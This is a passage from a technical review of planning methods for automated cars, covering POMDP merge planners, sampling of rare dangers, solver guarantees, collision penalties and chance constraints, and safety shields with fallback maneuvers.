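The ego car has five actions: merge, give way, drive more assertively, drive more cautiously, or continue as before. Each action is a driving program that sets the acceleration ten times per second until a condition is met, such as when the approaching car has passed. The solver is a Monte Carlo tree search with progressive widening, and its roll-outs choose actions at random.

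The researchers compared their planner with five others on the same 100 simulated ramp merges, with four to seven vehicles on the road. They counted a run as unsafe if the time gap or time to collision between the ego car and the car behind it was too short.

| Planner | What it knows or assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arbabi and colleagues' planner | Learns about drivers during the merge | No unsafe runs with enough search; nearly as fast as full knowledge |
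| Full knowledge | Knows the future exactly | Upper limit on performance |
| QMDP | Drivers' traits known after the next action | About as fast; slightly lower reward |
| Tree search without learning | Cannot reduce its uncertainty | Slow and defensive |
| Tree search, normal drivers | Everyone drives normally | Most unsafe runs |
| Fixed rules | Merges only into large gaps | No unsafe runs, but slowest |

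The planner that assumed normal drivers earned a lower average reward as the number of simulations per decision rose above 16, because the extra search made it rely more on its wrong model of other drivers.

QMDP did almost as well as the full planner, as it had in some of Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway tests. Arbabi and colleagues conclude that information-gathering actions helped little on average in this scenario. A car on a ramp has to drive towards the merging zone anyway, and other drivers react to it as it approaches.

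The training data came from the researchers' own traffic simulator, so the network learned to predict simulated drivers, and the results do not show how well it would predict real ones. Seeing no unsafe runs in 100 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 3%. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because each simulation took about 200 milliseconds in their Python program, and the case studies used 150 simulations per decision, or about 30 seconds.

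### An intersection planner on a highway ramp

Kollarčík and Hanzálek (2024) adapted their intersection planner to highway merging in *POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for On-Ramp Highway Merging*. They kept the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the Adaptive Belief Tree (ABT) solver and the compact description of other cars, which gives each car's lane label, distance along that lane and speed.

The model needs more variables than at an intersection because the ego car has to change lanes. The state now includes the car's distance from the middle of the lane. Each action combines one of five accelerations from −1 to 1 m/s² with one of seven heading angles from −2 to 2 degrees. At 22 m/s, a heading angle of 2 degrees moves the car sideways at about 0.8 m/s.

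Choosing among these 35 actions once per second for ten seconds gives 2.8 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences, compared with about 10 million if the planner chooses only the acceleration. The planner used 10,000 episodes and 1,000 particles, more than three times the intersection planner's defaults.

Merging involves less hidden information than crossing an intersection, because highway lanes run side by side while intersection routes overlap. A car's distance from the middle of a lane therefore nearly always identifies which lane it is in. The model has no variable for willingness to yield. The main remaining uncertainty is the other drivers' desired speed, which varies with a standard deviation of 3 m/s.

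The tests used three scenes from exiD, a set of aerial recordings of German highway entries and exits. The ego car replaced the merging car in each recording and made 30 runs per scene:

| Starting speed | What the ego car did | Time to change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | Accelerated steadily at about 0.5 m/s² | Within 4 s |
| 22 m/s | Accelerated gradually, much like the recorded driver | About 8 s |
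| 20.5 m/s | Held its speed and let a faster car pass | Within 8 s |

The ego car merged without a collision in all 90 runs. But the recorded cars could not react to it, and in the first scene the car behind came very close after the merge. Kollarčík and Hanzálek attribute this to the recording, in which the original car merged farther ahead, and argue that a real driver would have had time to slow down. That is plausible, but a test with recorded cars cannot confirm it. With only three scenes and no other planner for comparison, the results show that the method carries over to ramps with room to merge, but they don't show whether it can negotiate for a gap.

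The researchers say the computing time is suitable for real-time use but give no measurements. Their intersection planner had needed about 0.75 seconds per decision with 3,000 episodes.

### Merging without a POMDP search

Bouton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to move the computation to a training phase of about 40 minutes, after which choosing an action takes very little time. Their network receives the ego car's motion and, for each of four nearby cars, the position, the speed and the probability that the driver is cooperative. Every half second it outputs a change in acceleration, or a command to brake hard or stop braking.

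A simple Bayesian filter estimates the probability that each driver will cooperate by predicting the car's motion with c = 1 and with c = 0 and comparing both predictions with what happened. The filter assumes a position error of one metre so that a single observation is not conclusive. If the two predictions are a metre apart and the car is exactly where a cooperative driver would be, the position alone raises the probability of cooperation from 50% to about 62%.

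In 1,000 merges into dense traffic, the network given these probabilities collided in about 0.6% of runs, compared with 2% for a network given only positions and speeds. A tree search given every driver's true cooperation level had no collisions, but it often failed to merge in time; the networks rarely did. Bouton and colleagues attribute the search's delays to its limit of half a second of computation per decision.

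One collision in roughly 170 merges is far too many for a real car, and the researchers write that such a network would need a separate safety mechanism. They also suggest using the network to guide a search, as Fischer and colleagues later did in the learned-guidance planner described above.

*Speed Optimization Algorithm based on Deterministic Markov Decision Process* (Goto, Toda and Kumano, 2025) describes a Honda planner that removes the uncertainty and plans exactly against a fixed prediction. The planner extrapolates the motion of the other cars and marks the positions near them as forbidden at each moment. It then works backwards from the end of the plan to find the best series of jerks for the ego car. The state contains only time and the ego car's position, speed and acceleration.

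This problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid, but the number of states grows quickly as the grid becomes finer. Halving the time step multiplies the number of states by 128, and halving the jerk step multiplies it by 16. The planner saves time by calculating only the states the car can reach.

Planning took 8.1 milliseconds on average and 23.3 at most, well within the 0.1-second planning cycle. Goto and colleagues also ran the planner on a real car on a test course, where a second car sped up to get in its way. The planner got the other cars' positions from satellite-based measuring equipment instead of the ego car's sensors. The researchers say they have not yet evaluated the method enough.

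This planner finds a collision-free plan if one exists on the grid, but the plan is collision-free only if the other cars move as predicted. In its model, other drivers never make room for the ego car. In dense traffic, the forbidden zones around neighboring cars would join into one, and the ego car would have to wait.

*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that keeps a belief about other drivers' intent without building a belief tree. The planner predicts how each planned action will change that belief, whereas most controllers that learn during a drive plan as if their current belief will last until the end of the horizon. An action that draws out a clear reaction can then score better because it makes the later part of the plan less uncertain.

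The planner optimizes one sequence of actions, so it has to replan when a driver reacts differently than expected, but this approach spares the designers from choosing a short list of actions. The solver starts from random action sequences and refines them in small steps towards low-cost ones. This suits a merge, where passing ahead of a car and falling in behind may both be good plans, but anything in between is bad.

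Knaup and colleagues tested the method on small model cars, some of them driven by people. The test was more realistic than most simulations because these drivers did not follow a formula that the planner knew. But people driving model cars are in no danger if they collide, so they may yield differently than they would on a highway.

In *Vec-QMDP*, described earlier, a predictor forecasts the traffic once, before planning starts. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate forecast for every plan it considers. The controller draws many random variations of its current plan. For each one, a neural network trained on recorded traffic generates several possible responses from other drivers, step by step. The prediction at each step uses the ego car's motion only up to that point,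 so the simulated drivers cannot react to a move before it happens.

The controller then averages the plans, weighting each in proportion to exp(−S/β), where S is the plan's average cost over the responses. A smaller β favors low-cost plans more strongly. With β = 1, a plan gets about 7.4 times the weight of one whose average cost is two points higher.

In simulation, Mustafa and colleagues found this safer and more efficient than planning with fixed predictions. The network can represent kinds of behavior that the IDM leaves out. But it must generate several responses to each plan, so 100 plans with ten responses each require 1,000 simulated futures. The planner also has no separate belief about whether a driver is cooperative, which makes it harder to check why it predicted that a driver would yield.

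### Forcing other drivers to yield

Mustafa and colleagues object that a planner whose predictions of other drivers depend on the ego car's plan may learn to force those drivers to react. In such a planner, the ego car moves first and the other drivers adapt, so cutting in can look safe because the simulated drivers always brake in time.

Under the cooperation rule above, suppose a driver with c = 0.5 is four seconds from the merge point and the ego car is 15 metres away. At 5 m/s, the ego car will arrive in three seconds and the driver will not yield. At just over 7.5 m/s, it would arrive in less than two seconds and the driver would yield. A planner using this model can therefore get a reluctant driver to yield by approaching faster.

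The reward function may leave out the merge's effect on the other driver. Suppose a friendly driver who wants to travel at 50 km/h is moving at 10 m/s when the ego car merges 8 metres ahead at 8 m/s. With Hubmann's settings, the IDM predicts that the driver will brake at about 5.2 m/s². The reward function penalizes the ego car's acceleration and any collision, but not this braking. The early POMCP planner for the T-junction also had no penalty for making other drivers brake.

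In Arbabi and colleagues' reward function, the planner earns 5 points for completing the merge, loses 0.3 for each decision before that, and loses 5 if another car brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. A merge that forces such braking therefore earns nothing. With their discount factor of 0.9, waiting up to nine more decisions for a clean gap scores better than merging now and forcing another car to brake that hard.

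Braking at 3.9 m/s² falls just below the threshold and receives no penalty. A second penalty of 10 points covers some of these cases by discouraging the ego car from moving in too close ahead of another car. It also keeps the planner away from near-collisions, where its predictions are unreliable because the network's training data contained none.

Designers can also limit how hard the simulated drivers brake, as Hubmann does with the extra 1.5 m/s² in the intersection planner. If a car is 8 metres behind the ego car, closing at 6 m/s, and brakes at 1.5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 12 metres before the speeds match, so the planner would predict a collision and reject the merge. If its model let drivers brake at 4 m/s², the gap would shrink by only 4.5 metres, and the merge would look safe. With a limit of zero, the planner again assumes that nobody yields, and the freezing returns.

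Mustafa and colleagues rely on estimates of collision risk. The network generates several responses to each plan, and some simulated drivers may fail to yield, which gives the plan a risk of collision. This discourages plans that depend on other drivers yielding. A risk estimate alone would not protect drivers who brake in time, so a planner needs a separate penalty for their braking.

These penalties can make a planner overly cautious if it cannot learn about the drivers around it. In tests by Arbabi and colleagues, the tree search without learning drove defensively no matter how long it searched, because it could never rule out that the next driver was aggressive.

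Other drivers may also take advantage of a cautious car. Arbabi and colleagues simulated a driver who behaved normally for three seconds, then sped up to close the gap. The ego car abandoned the merge and braked to a stop near the end of the merging zone. Its network could revise its estimate of the driver's behavior because it kept taking in new observations. The particle filter of Kruse and colleagues treats cooperation as fixed during a merge and shifts each estimate by at most 0.05 per update, so once all its particles are close to 1, it needs about 20 updates to get near 0.

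## How approximation errors affect safety

A planner can have a wrong belief about another driver, for example when it is slow to notice that the driver is aggressive. It can also sample too few futures, plan over too short a horizon, or use a reward function that penalizes collisions too little. Any of these errors can cause a collision or an unnecessary stop. More computing power reduces the errors from sampling and from a short horizon, but it cannot correct a wrong driver model or a badly chosen reward.

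### Rare events missing from the sample

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an approaching driver will ignore a stop sign and hit the ego car if it pulls out. When Jin and colleagues compared Hi-Drive and Vec-QMDP, each planner used 64 sampled scenarios. The chance that none of the 64 includes this behavior is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%, and in that case the planner calculates no collision risk from pulling out.

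With a collision penalty of 10,000 points, the behavior should lower the value of going by 100 points. The sampled loss is zero in the 53% of plans where no scenario contains the behavior, 156 points in the 34% where exactly one does, and more in the rest. If waiting loses 60 points, the ego car should wait, but it goes in 53% of its plans. If waiting loses 120 points, it should go, but it waits in the other 47%.

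Replanning helps only while the ego car can still abandon the crossing. Over five plans, each with fresh samples, there is a 98% chance that at least one misses the danger. This does little harm if the next plan can still stop the car, but a single such plan can cause a collision if it commits the car to crossing.

The planner needs about 300 scenarios to have a 95% chance of including an event with a 1% probability, and about 3,000 for an event with a 0.1% probability. Jin and colleagues suggest that Vec-QMDP does well in hard scenes because it can evaluate many futures and so detect unlikely, dangerous behavior. But most of those futures differ only in the ego car's actions. The search still has only 64 versions of other road users' behavior, and searching faster does not add a behavior that is missing from all 64.

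DESPOT's penalty on complicated policies cannot account for a danger missing from its sampled scenarios. Ye and colleagues specify that if the car receives an observation that is not in the tree, it follows a default policy from then on. The results can then be very different depending on whether the default is to brake or to hold speed.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous behaviors more often than they occur and gives each one less weight. If the planner draws state s with probability q(s) instead of b(s), it estimates a policy's value from K scenarios as

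V ≈ (1/K) Σ [b(s) / q(s)] · V(s)

where V(s) is the total reward in the scenario that starts from s. For the driver who ignores the stop sign, the planner could raise the probability from 1% to 25%:

| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of dangerous scenarios in 64 | 0.64 | 16 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 0.04 |
| Chance that all 64 miss the danger | 53% | About 1 in 100 million |
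| Typical error in the estimated loss | 124 points | 22 points |

The average estimate is 100 points either way, so the planner does not become more pessimistic. It becomes more consistent.

An earlier version of DESPOT with importance sampling relied on human experts to decide which behaviors to sample more often. *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) trains a neural network to decide this instead. The method is set up as a game in which the network chooses the sampling probabilities that make the planner's expected reward as low as possible, and the planner looks for the best policy under those probabilities. The network learns from this which routes of the surrounding road users threaten the ego car most.

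Danesh and colleagues trained LEADER on simulated versions of a square in Addis Ababa, a roundabout in Swindon and a highway in Singapore, and report that it drove more safely, quickly and smoothly than other risk-aware methods. However, it still crashed in about one run in eight in the HyPlan tests described earlier.

LEADER reweights only the routes drivers intend to take at the start of the plan. Random events later in a simulation, such as sudden braking, keep their ordinary probability.

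Drawing dangerous behavior too often causes a different problem. Suppose 20 road users each have a 1% chance of doing something dangerous, and the planner draws scenarios as if each chance were 25%. The future in which nobody does anything dangerous has a true probability of 82%, but the planner draws it only 0.3% of the time. That future is usually missing from all 64 scenarios, and when it does appear, it has a weight of about 258, so the value estimates become erratic. Jin and colleagues therefore raise the probabilities only for road users whose predicted paths cross the ego car's.

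In the Shanghai scenes described earlier, Hi-Drive collided in 1% of runs without importance sampling and in none with it. Jin and colleagues found that the average time to the goal rose by only 0.05 seconds, so the planner did not avoid collisions by driving much more slowly. The evidence is still weak, because a single difficult scene in the set of 100 could account for the whole 1%.

### Dangers beyond the horizon

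A planner with a horizon of h seconds first accounts for a stationary obstacle when the car is h seconds away from it. At speed v, the car must then brake at v / (2h) to stop in time. At 15 m/s, this is 1.9 m/s² with a four-second horizon and 3.75 m/s² with a two-second horizon. With a one-second horizon it is 7.5 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road.

A planner that checks for collisions only within its planning horizon can also accept a plan that ends in a position where braking can no longer prevent a crash.

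A short horizon can also keep the car waiting, because the plan may leave out the reward for reaching the other side. With a four-second horizon instead of a nine-second one, Hi-Drive avoided collisions but sometimes missed its goal. In one scene, the nine-second horizon let the ego car slow down early for a distant vehicle that was moving into its lane. The ego car changed lanes once that movement had become more likely.

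### What the solvers guarantee

Several solvers come with proofs that limit the errors from sampling. For DESPOT with K scenarios, Ye and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − τ, every policy π in the tree satisfies

V(π) ≥ [(1 − α) / (1 + α)] · V̂(π) − [R_max / ((1 + α)(1 − γ))] · [ln(4/τ) + |π| ln(K D |A||O|)] / (αK)

Here V̂ is the policy's average result in the sampled scenarios, |π| is its number of decision points, D is the depth of the tree, and α is any number between 0 and 1. All rewards are shifted so that none is negative. The result holds for all the policies at once, so it also holds for the one the planner picks because it looked best.

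The bound is loose for driving. It subtracts about 34,000 points, more than the penalty for three collisions, with 500 scenarios, a horizon of eight decisions, four actions, ten observations, a policy with five decision points, R_max = 10,000, γ = 0.95, α = 0.5 and τ = 0.05. Reducing that amount to 100 points takes roughly 250,000 scenarios.

DESPOT's bound does not apply to continuous measurements, because |O| is then infinite. For planners that represent each belief by weighted particles, Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* that, even with continuous measurements, the values of the approximate problem are close to the true ones with high probability. The number of particles required does not depend directly on the number of states or observations, which helps explain why a few particles can work even in a scene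 with many cars.

The formula again requires far more particles than any planner uses. For eight decisions, four actions, γ = 0.95, and an error within 1% of the largest possible value with 95% confidence, it gives about 46 billion. Rare behavior, which is also hard to sample, can raise this number because the formula includes the ratio of an observation's probability given what actually happened to its average probability. If one driver in 100 makes a certain movement and the others never do, that ratio is 100 and the number rises to 640 billion.

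These guarantees hold only with a certain probability. Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, derived limits that hold with certainty and that the planner can calculate at any moment during the search. In the simplest case, the error for a given policy is at most

R_max · Σₜ (1 − Pₜ)

where Pₜ is the total probability of the histories explored up to step t. If the lowest possible value of one action exceeds the highest possible value of every other, the planner has proved that it is the best and can stop.

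Suppose a policy can lead to ten equally likely observations at each step. At best, 2,000 simulations cover all three-step histories, 20% of four-step histories and 2% of five-step histories. Over eight steps, the unexplored shares add up to about 4.8, so with R_max = 10,000 the limit is 48,000 points. A tighter cap on future rewards would lower this limit, but after five steps nearly all the probability is unexplored.

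Barenboim and Indelman tested the idea on small benchmark problems. With 15 decisions in the Tiger problem, a version of POMCP guided by these limits averaged 1.53 points, while ordinary POMCP averaged −5.59. In a navigation task, ordinary POMCP did better, with 68.5 points to 61.2, because the new version explores more cautiously. The method needs discrete states and observations and an explicit probability for every transition, which a driving simulator often does not provide.

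All three guarantees compare the planner's answer with the best answer for the same model. If the model is wrong about how people drive, a planner can satisfy all three and still pull out in front of a car that does not stop.

### A wrong model of other drivers

In the merge example, the best plan at p = 0.8 is to wait and then go if the driver slows. If going ahead of an unwilling driver ends in a collision, this plan has a collision probability of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. Suppose unwilling drivers actually slow 30% of the time instead of 10%, perhaps because many of them are looking for a parking space. The collision probability is then 6%, and the plan is worth −0.9 instead of 3.06. An exact solver using the 10% figure would still compute 3.06, and more samples would only bring an approximate solver closer to that wrong value.

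Underestimating how many drivers yield wastes time. If the planner is set to assume that 50% of drivers yield when 80% do, it waits twice and gives up five points.

In the merging tests described earlier, expecting every driver to yield led to hard braking, and a planner with a wrong driver model did worse the longer it searched.

Hi-Drive's results on nuPlan add indirect evidence. Jin and colleagues found that pedestrians who did not react to the ego car caused all of its collisions in the regular scenes and about two thirds of those in the hard ones. This is a weakness of the simulation, since most real people would step back. But someone looking at a phone may not, and a planner that relies on a reaction is unsafe around them.

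Even a recorded human drive scores differently depending on how the surrounding traffic behaves. Jin and colleagues report that human drives scored 93.5 in regular scenes and 86.0 in hard ones when the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths, but 80.3 and 68.8 among simulated cars that react. Much of the drop occurs because a replayed drive cannot adapt when the cars around it end up in different places, but the drop also shows that the simulated drivers do not move as the real ones did. PDM-Hybrid, a planner that does adapt, scored higher among reacting cars in the hard scenes, with 76.1 compared to 66.1 among recorded cars. A good score with one kind of simulated driver is therefore weak evidence of how a planner would perform among real drivers.

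The model of the sensors can be wrong too. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has to recognize the color of a traffic light in bad weather. An image classifier may be confident but wrong, and Bayes' rule then moves the belief strongly in the wrong direction. Their planner estimates how reliable each classification is and ignores unreliable ones or gives them less weight. In their tests, this made the planner more robust to corrupted images.

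### Why a collision penalty is not a limit

Even a perfect solver with a perfect model accepts some collisions if the reward function makes them worthwhile. If a collision costs C points, the planner accepts an extra collision probability of up to g / C to gain g points. With the penalties in Hubmann's planner for blocked views, avoiding one second of standing still offsets an 11% chance of a collision. The planner rarely has to take such a risk, because creeping forward or slowing down early usually loses less reward, but the reward function does not forbid it.

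In the merge, the planner accepts the 2% risk until the penalty exceeds about 350 points. This threshold varies with the situation. If 99% of drivers yield, the same plan has a 0.1% collision probability, and the planner accepts it until the penalty exceeds about 8,700 points.

If designers make the penalty large enough, the best plan is never to move, because every maneuver in traffic carries some risk. A larger penalty also magnifies the sampling error. In the example with 64 scenarios, raising the penalty tenfold increases the typical error from 124 points to 1,240, while the points lost by waiting stay the same. The planner's choices then depend even more on which scenarios it happened to draw.

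### Limiting the probability of a collision

A chance constraint separates safety from the other goals. The planner maximizes the reward for speed and comfort, but only among plans whose collision probability is below a limit.

Suppose the risk in the merge is limited to 1%. At p = 0.8, the plan to wait and then go if the driver slows has a risk of 2%, so the ego car has to wait twice instead, which has a value five points lower. The plan meets the limit once p reaches 0.9. For p between 0.53 and 0.9, the limit therefore makes the car more cautious than it would be if it considered only the reward.

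Taş, Hauser and Stiller (2018), in *Decision-Time Postponing Motion Planning for Combinatorial Uncertain Maneuvering*, applied a limit of this kind at a simulated uncontrolled intersection. Instead of searching a belief tree, their planner optimizes two trajectories together, one for passing ahead of the other car and one for yielding, and can require them to be identical until the next replanning step. If the other driver's intention is still unclear, the ego car follows the shared part and decides later. The planner rules out any maneuver whose collision probability is too high, and if both exceed the limit, the car can brake fully.

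At the first moment when both maneuvers were possible, postponing the decision lowered the cost of yielding from 113 to 67 but raised the cost of passing ahead from 115 to 135. The estimated collision probabilities were about 1% to 4%, but the real risk would be lower because these estimates leave out any later evasive action. The planner calculates them from a bell-shaped distribution of the other car's position and treats that driver's settings in the Intelligent Driver Model as known, so if the driver model is wrong, the constraint is wrong too.

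A sampling-based planner also cannot check a collision probability limit of 0.1% with 64 ordinary scenarios, because even if none of them ends in a collision, the true probability could still be as high as 4.6%. Some POMDP solvers handle chance constraints directly, but Danesh and colleagues point out that these solvers need a computationally intensive offline stage and scale poorly to large problems.

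### Fallback maneuvers and shields

The car can check that it will have a safe maneuver available instead of estimating a probability. Before it carries out the next part of a plan, it checks that a maneuver such as full braking will still be safe afterwards, for every position that other road users could reach within set limits on speed and acceleration. If no new plan passes, the car carries out the fallback it verified in the previous cycle. It therefore always has a safe maneuver available, as long as it starts in a safe state and the limits hold.

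The fallback has to leave the ego car somewhere safe. Braking works before the car enters a junction, but if it stops in the crossing lane, it may be hit. Once it has entered, it may have to drive on and clear the junction instead.

A shield, or safety filter, checks the action an existing planner chooses and replaces it with a fallback if it is unsafe. The filter may calculate every movement other road users could make, or it may apply simpler rules for safe distances, such as those of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. Either type can catch an unsafe action whether the planner's mistake came from too few samples, a short horizon or a badly chosen reward.

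*Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments*, Taş's doctoral thesis (Tas, 2023), presents an optimization-based planner that weighs several maneuvers by their probability. The planner always keeps a fallback that satisfies a chance constraint, meaning that its risk is below a limit. This lets the car postpone a decision. The thesis also develops a POMDP planner and describes it as particularly suitable for modeling complex interactions.

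### Planning with the fallback in mind

A filter can make the ride abrupt if the planner doesn't account for it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) shows this with a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view ahead shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car has a target speed of 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs 25.5 metres to stop. To be able to stop within 15 metres, it has to slow to about 11.3 m/s.

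The contingency planner accepts a stretch of a plan only if it avoids collisions in the predicted future, in which no hidden car appears, and a fallback exists for every hidden car that could be there. It then chooses the passing plan with the lowest cost in the predicted future. It builds its tree in five levels and keeps only the best plan in each of 32 speed ranges, which limits it to about 16,500 stretches instead of 34 billion.

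The researchers compared this planner with two simpler versions of itself:

| Version | Nothing behind the crest | Stationary car behind the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden cars | Keeps its speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Adds a safety filter | Brakes hard, then accelerates rapidly | Brakes hard and just stops |
| Contingency planner | Slows early and smoothly | Stops in time |

The filter was enough to prevent the collision, but it triggered an emergency stop even on an empty road. The contingency planner avoided this because it accounted for the fallback from the start. The comparison used one simulated lane, assumed perfect detection of everything in view and included no planners from other research groups. It clearly shows why the planner should account for the filter, but it doesn't show how well the method would handle an intersection.

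A POMDP planner with phantom vehicles also slows down before a blocked view, but it needs an estimate of the probability that a hidden car exists. The contingency planner does not use this probability, so errors in the estimate cannot affect it, but it also slows the vehicle by the same amount whether a hidden car is there half the time or once a year.

The check makes the ego car most cautious in a dense merge. Suppose the car behind a gap is 5 metres from the ego car and travelling at the same speed. If the check allows for that car accelerating at 3 m/s², the distance could close in 1.8 seconds, and the fallback would have to avoid a collision even then. Such a check rejects most merges that depend on another driver yielding, so the ego car freezes again. Designers can avoid this by assuming that drivers will brake for a car already in their lane, but then the safety guarantee holds only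 if they do. Nyberg and colleagues similarly limit what other drivers can do by assuming that they obey traffic rules.

A POMDP planner could include the shield in its simulations so that actions that trigger emergency braking get low values, but it would then have to run the worst-case check thousands of times per plan. Nyberg and colleagues suggest using the exact check only for the next action and a learned approximation for later ones.

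### Tests on real roads

Most of the evidence on errors and remedies comes from simulation, including the tests of importance sampling in Hi-Drive and LEADER, of the intersection planner with a collision limit, and of the contingency planner. Tas's thesis reports that its optimization-based planner did well in both simulation and driving experiments.

The road tests described earlier, such as those by Sezer and colleagues and by Wray, show that POMDP planners can run with real sensors and delays, but the tests are far too small to measure how often a planner causes a collision. A car would have to complete about 30,000 crossings without a collision to show with 95% confidence that it collides in fewer than one in 10,000, and it would have to start again after every significant change to the software.

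Public crash reports show that hidden road users are a danger for automated cars. Nyberg and colleagues describe three collisions of driverless Waymo cars between October 2023 and April 2024. A city bus, a delivery truck and an SUV each blocked the view of another road user at or near an intersection. The injuries were minor. The reports assign no blame, so it is unclear from them whether a different planner would have avoided the collisions.
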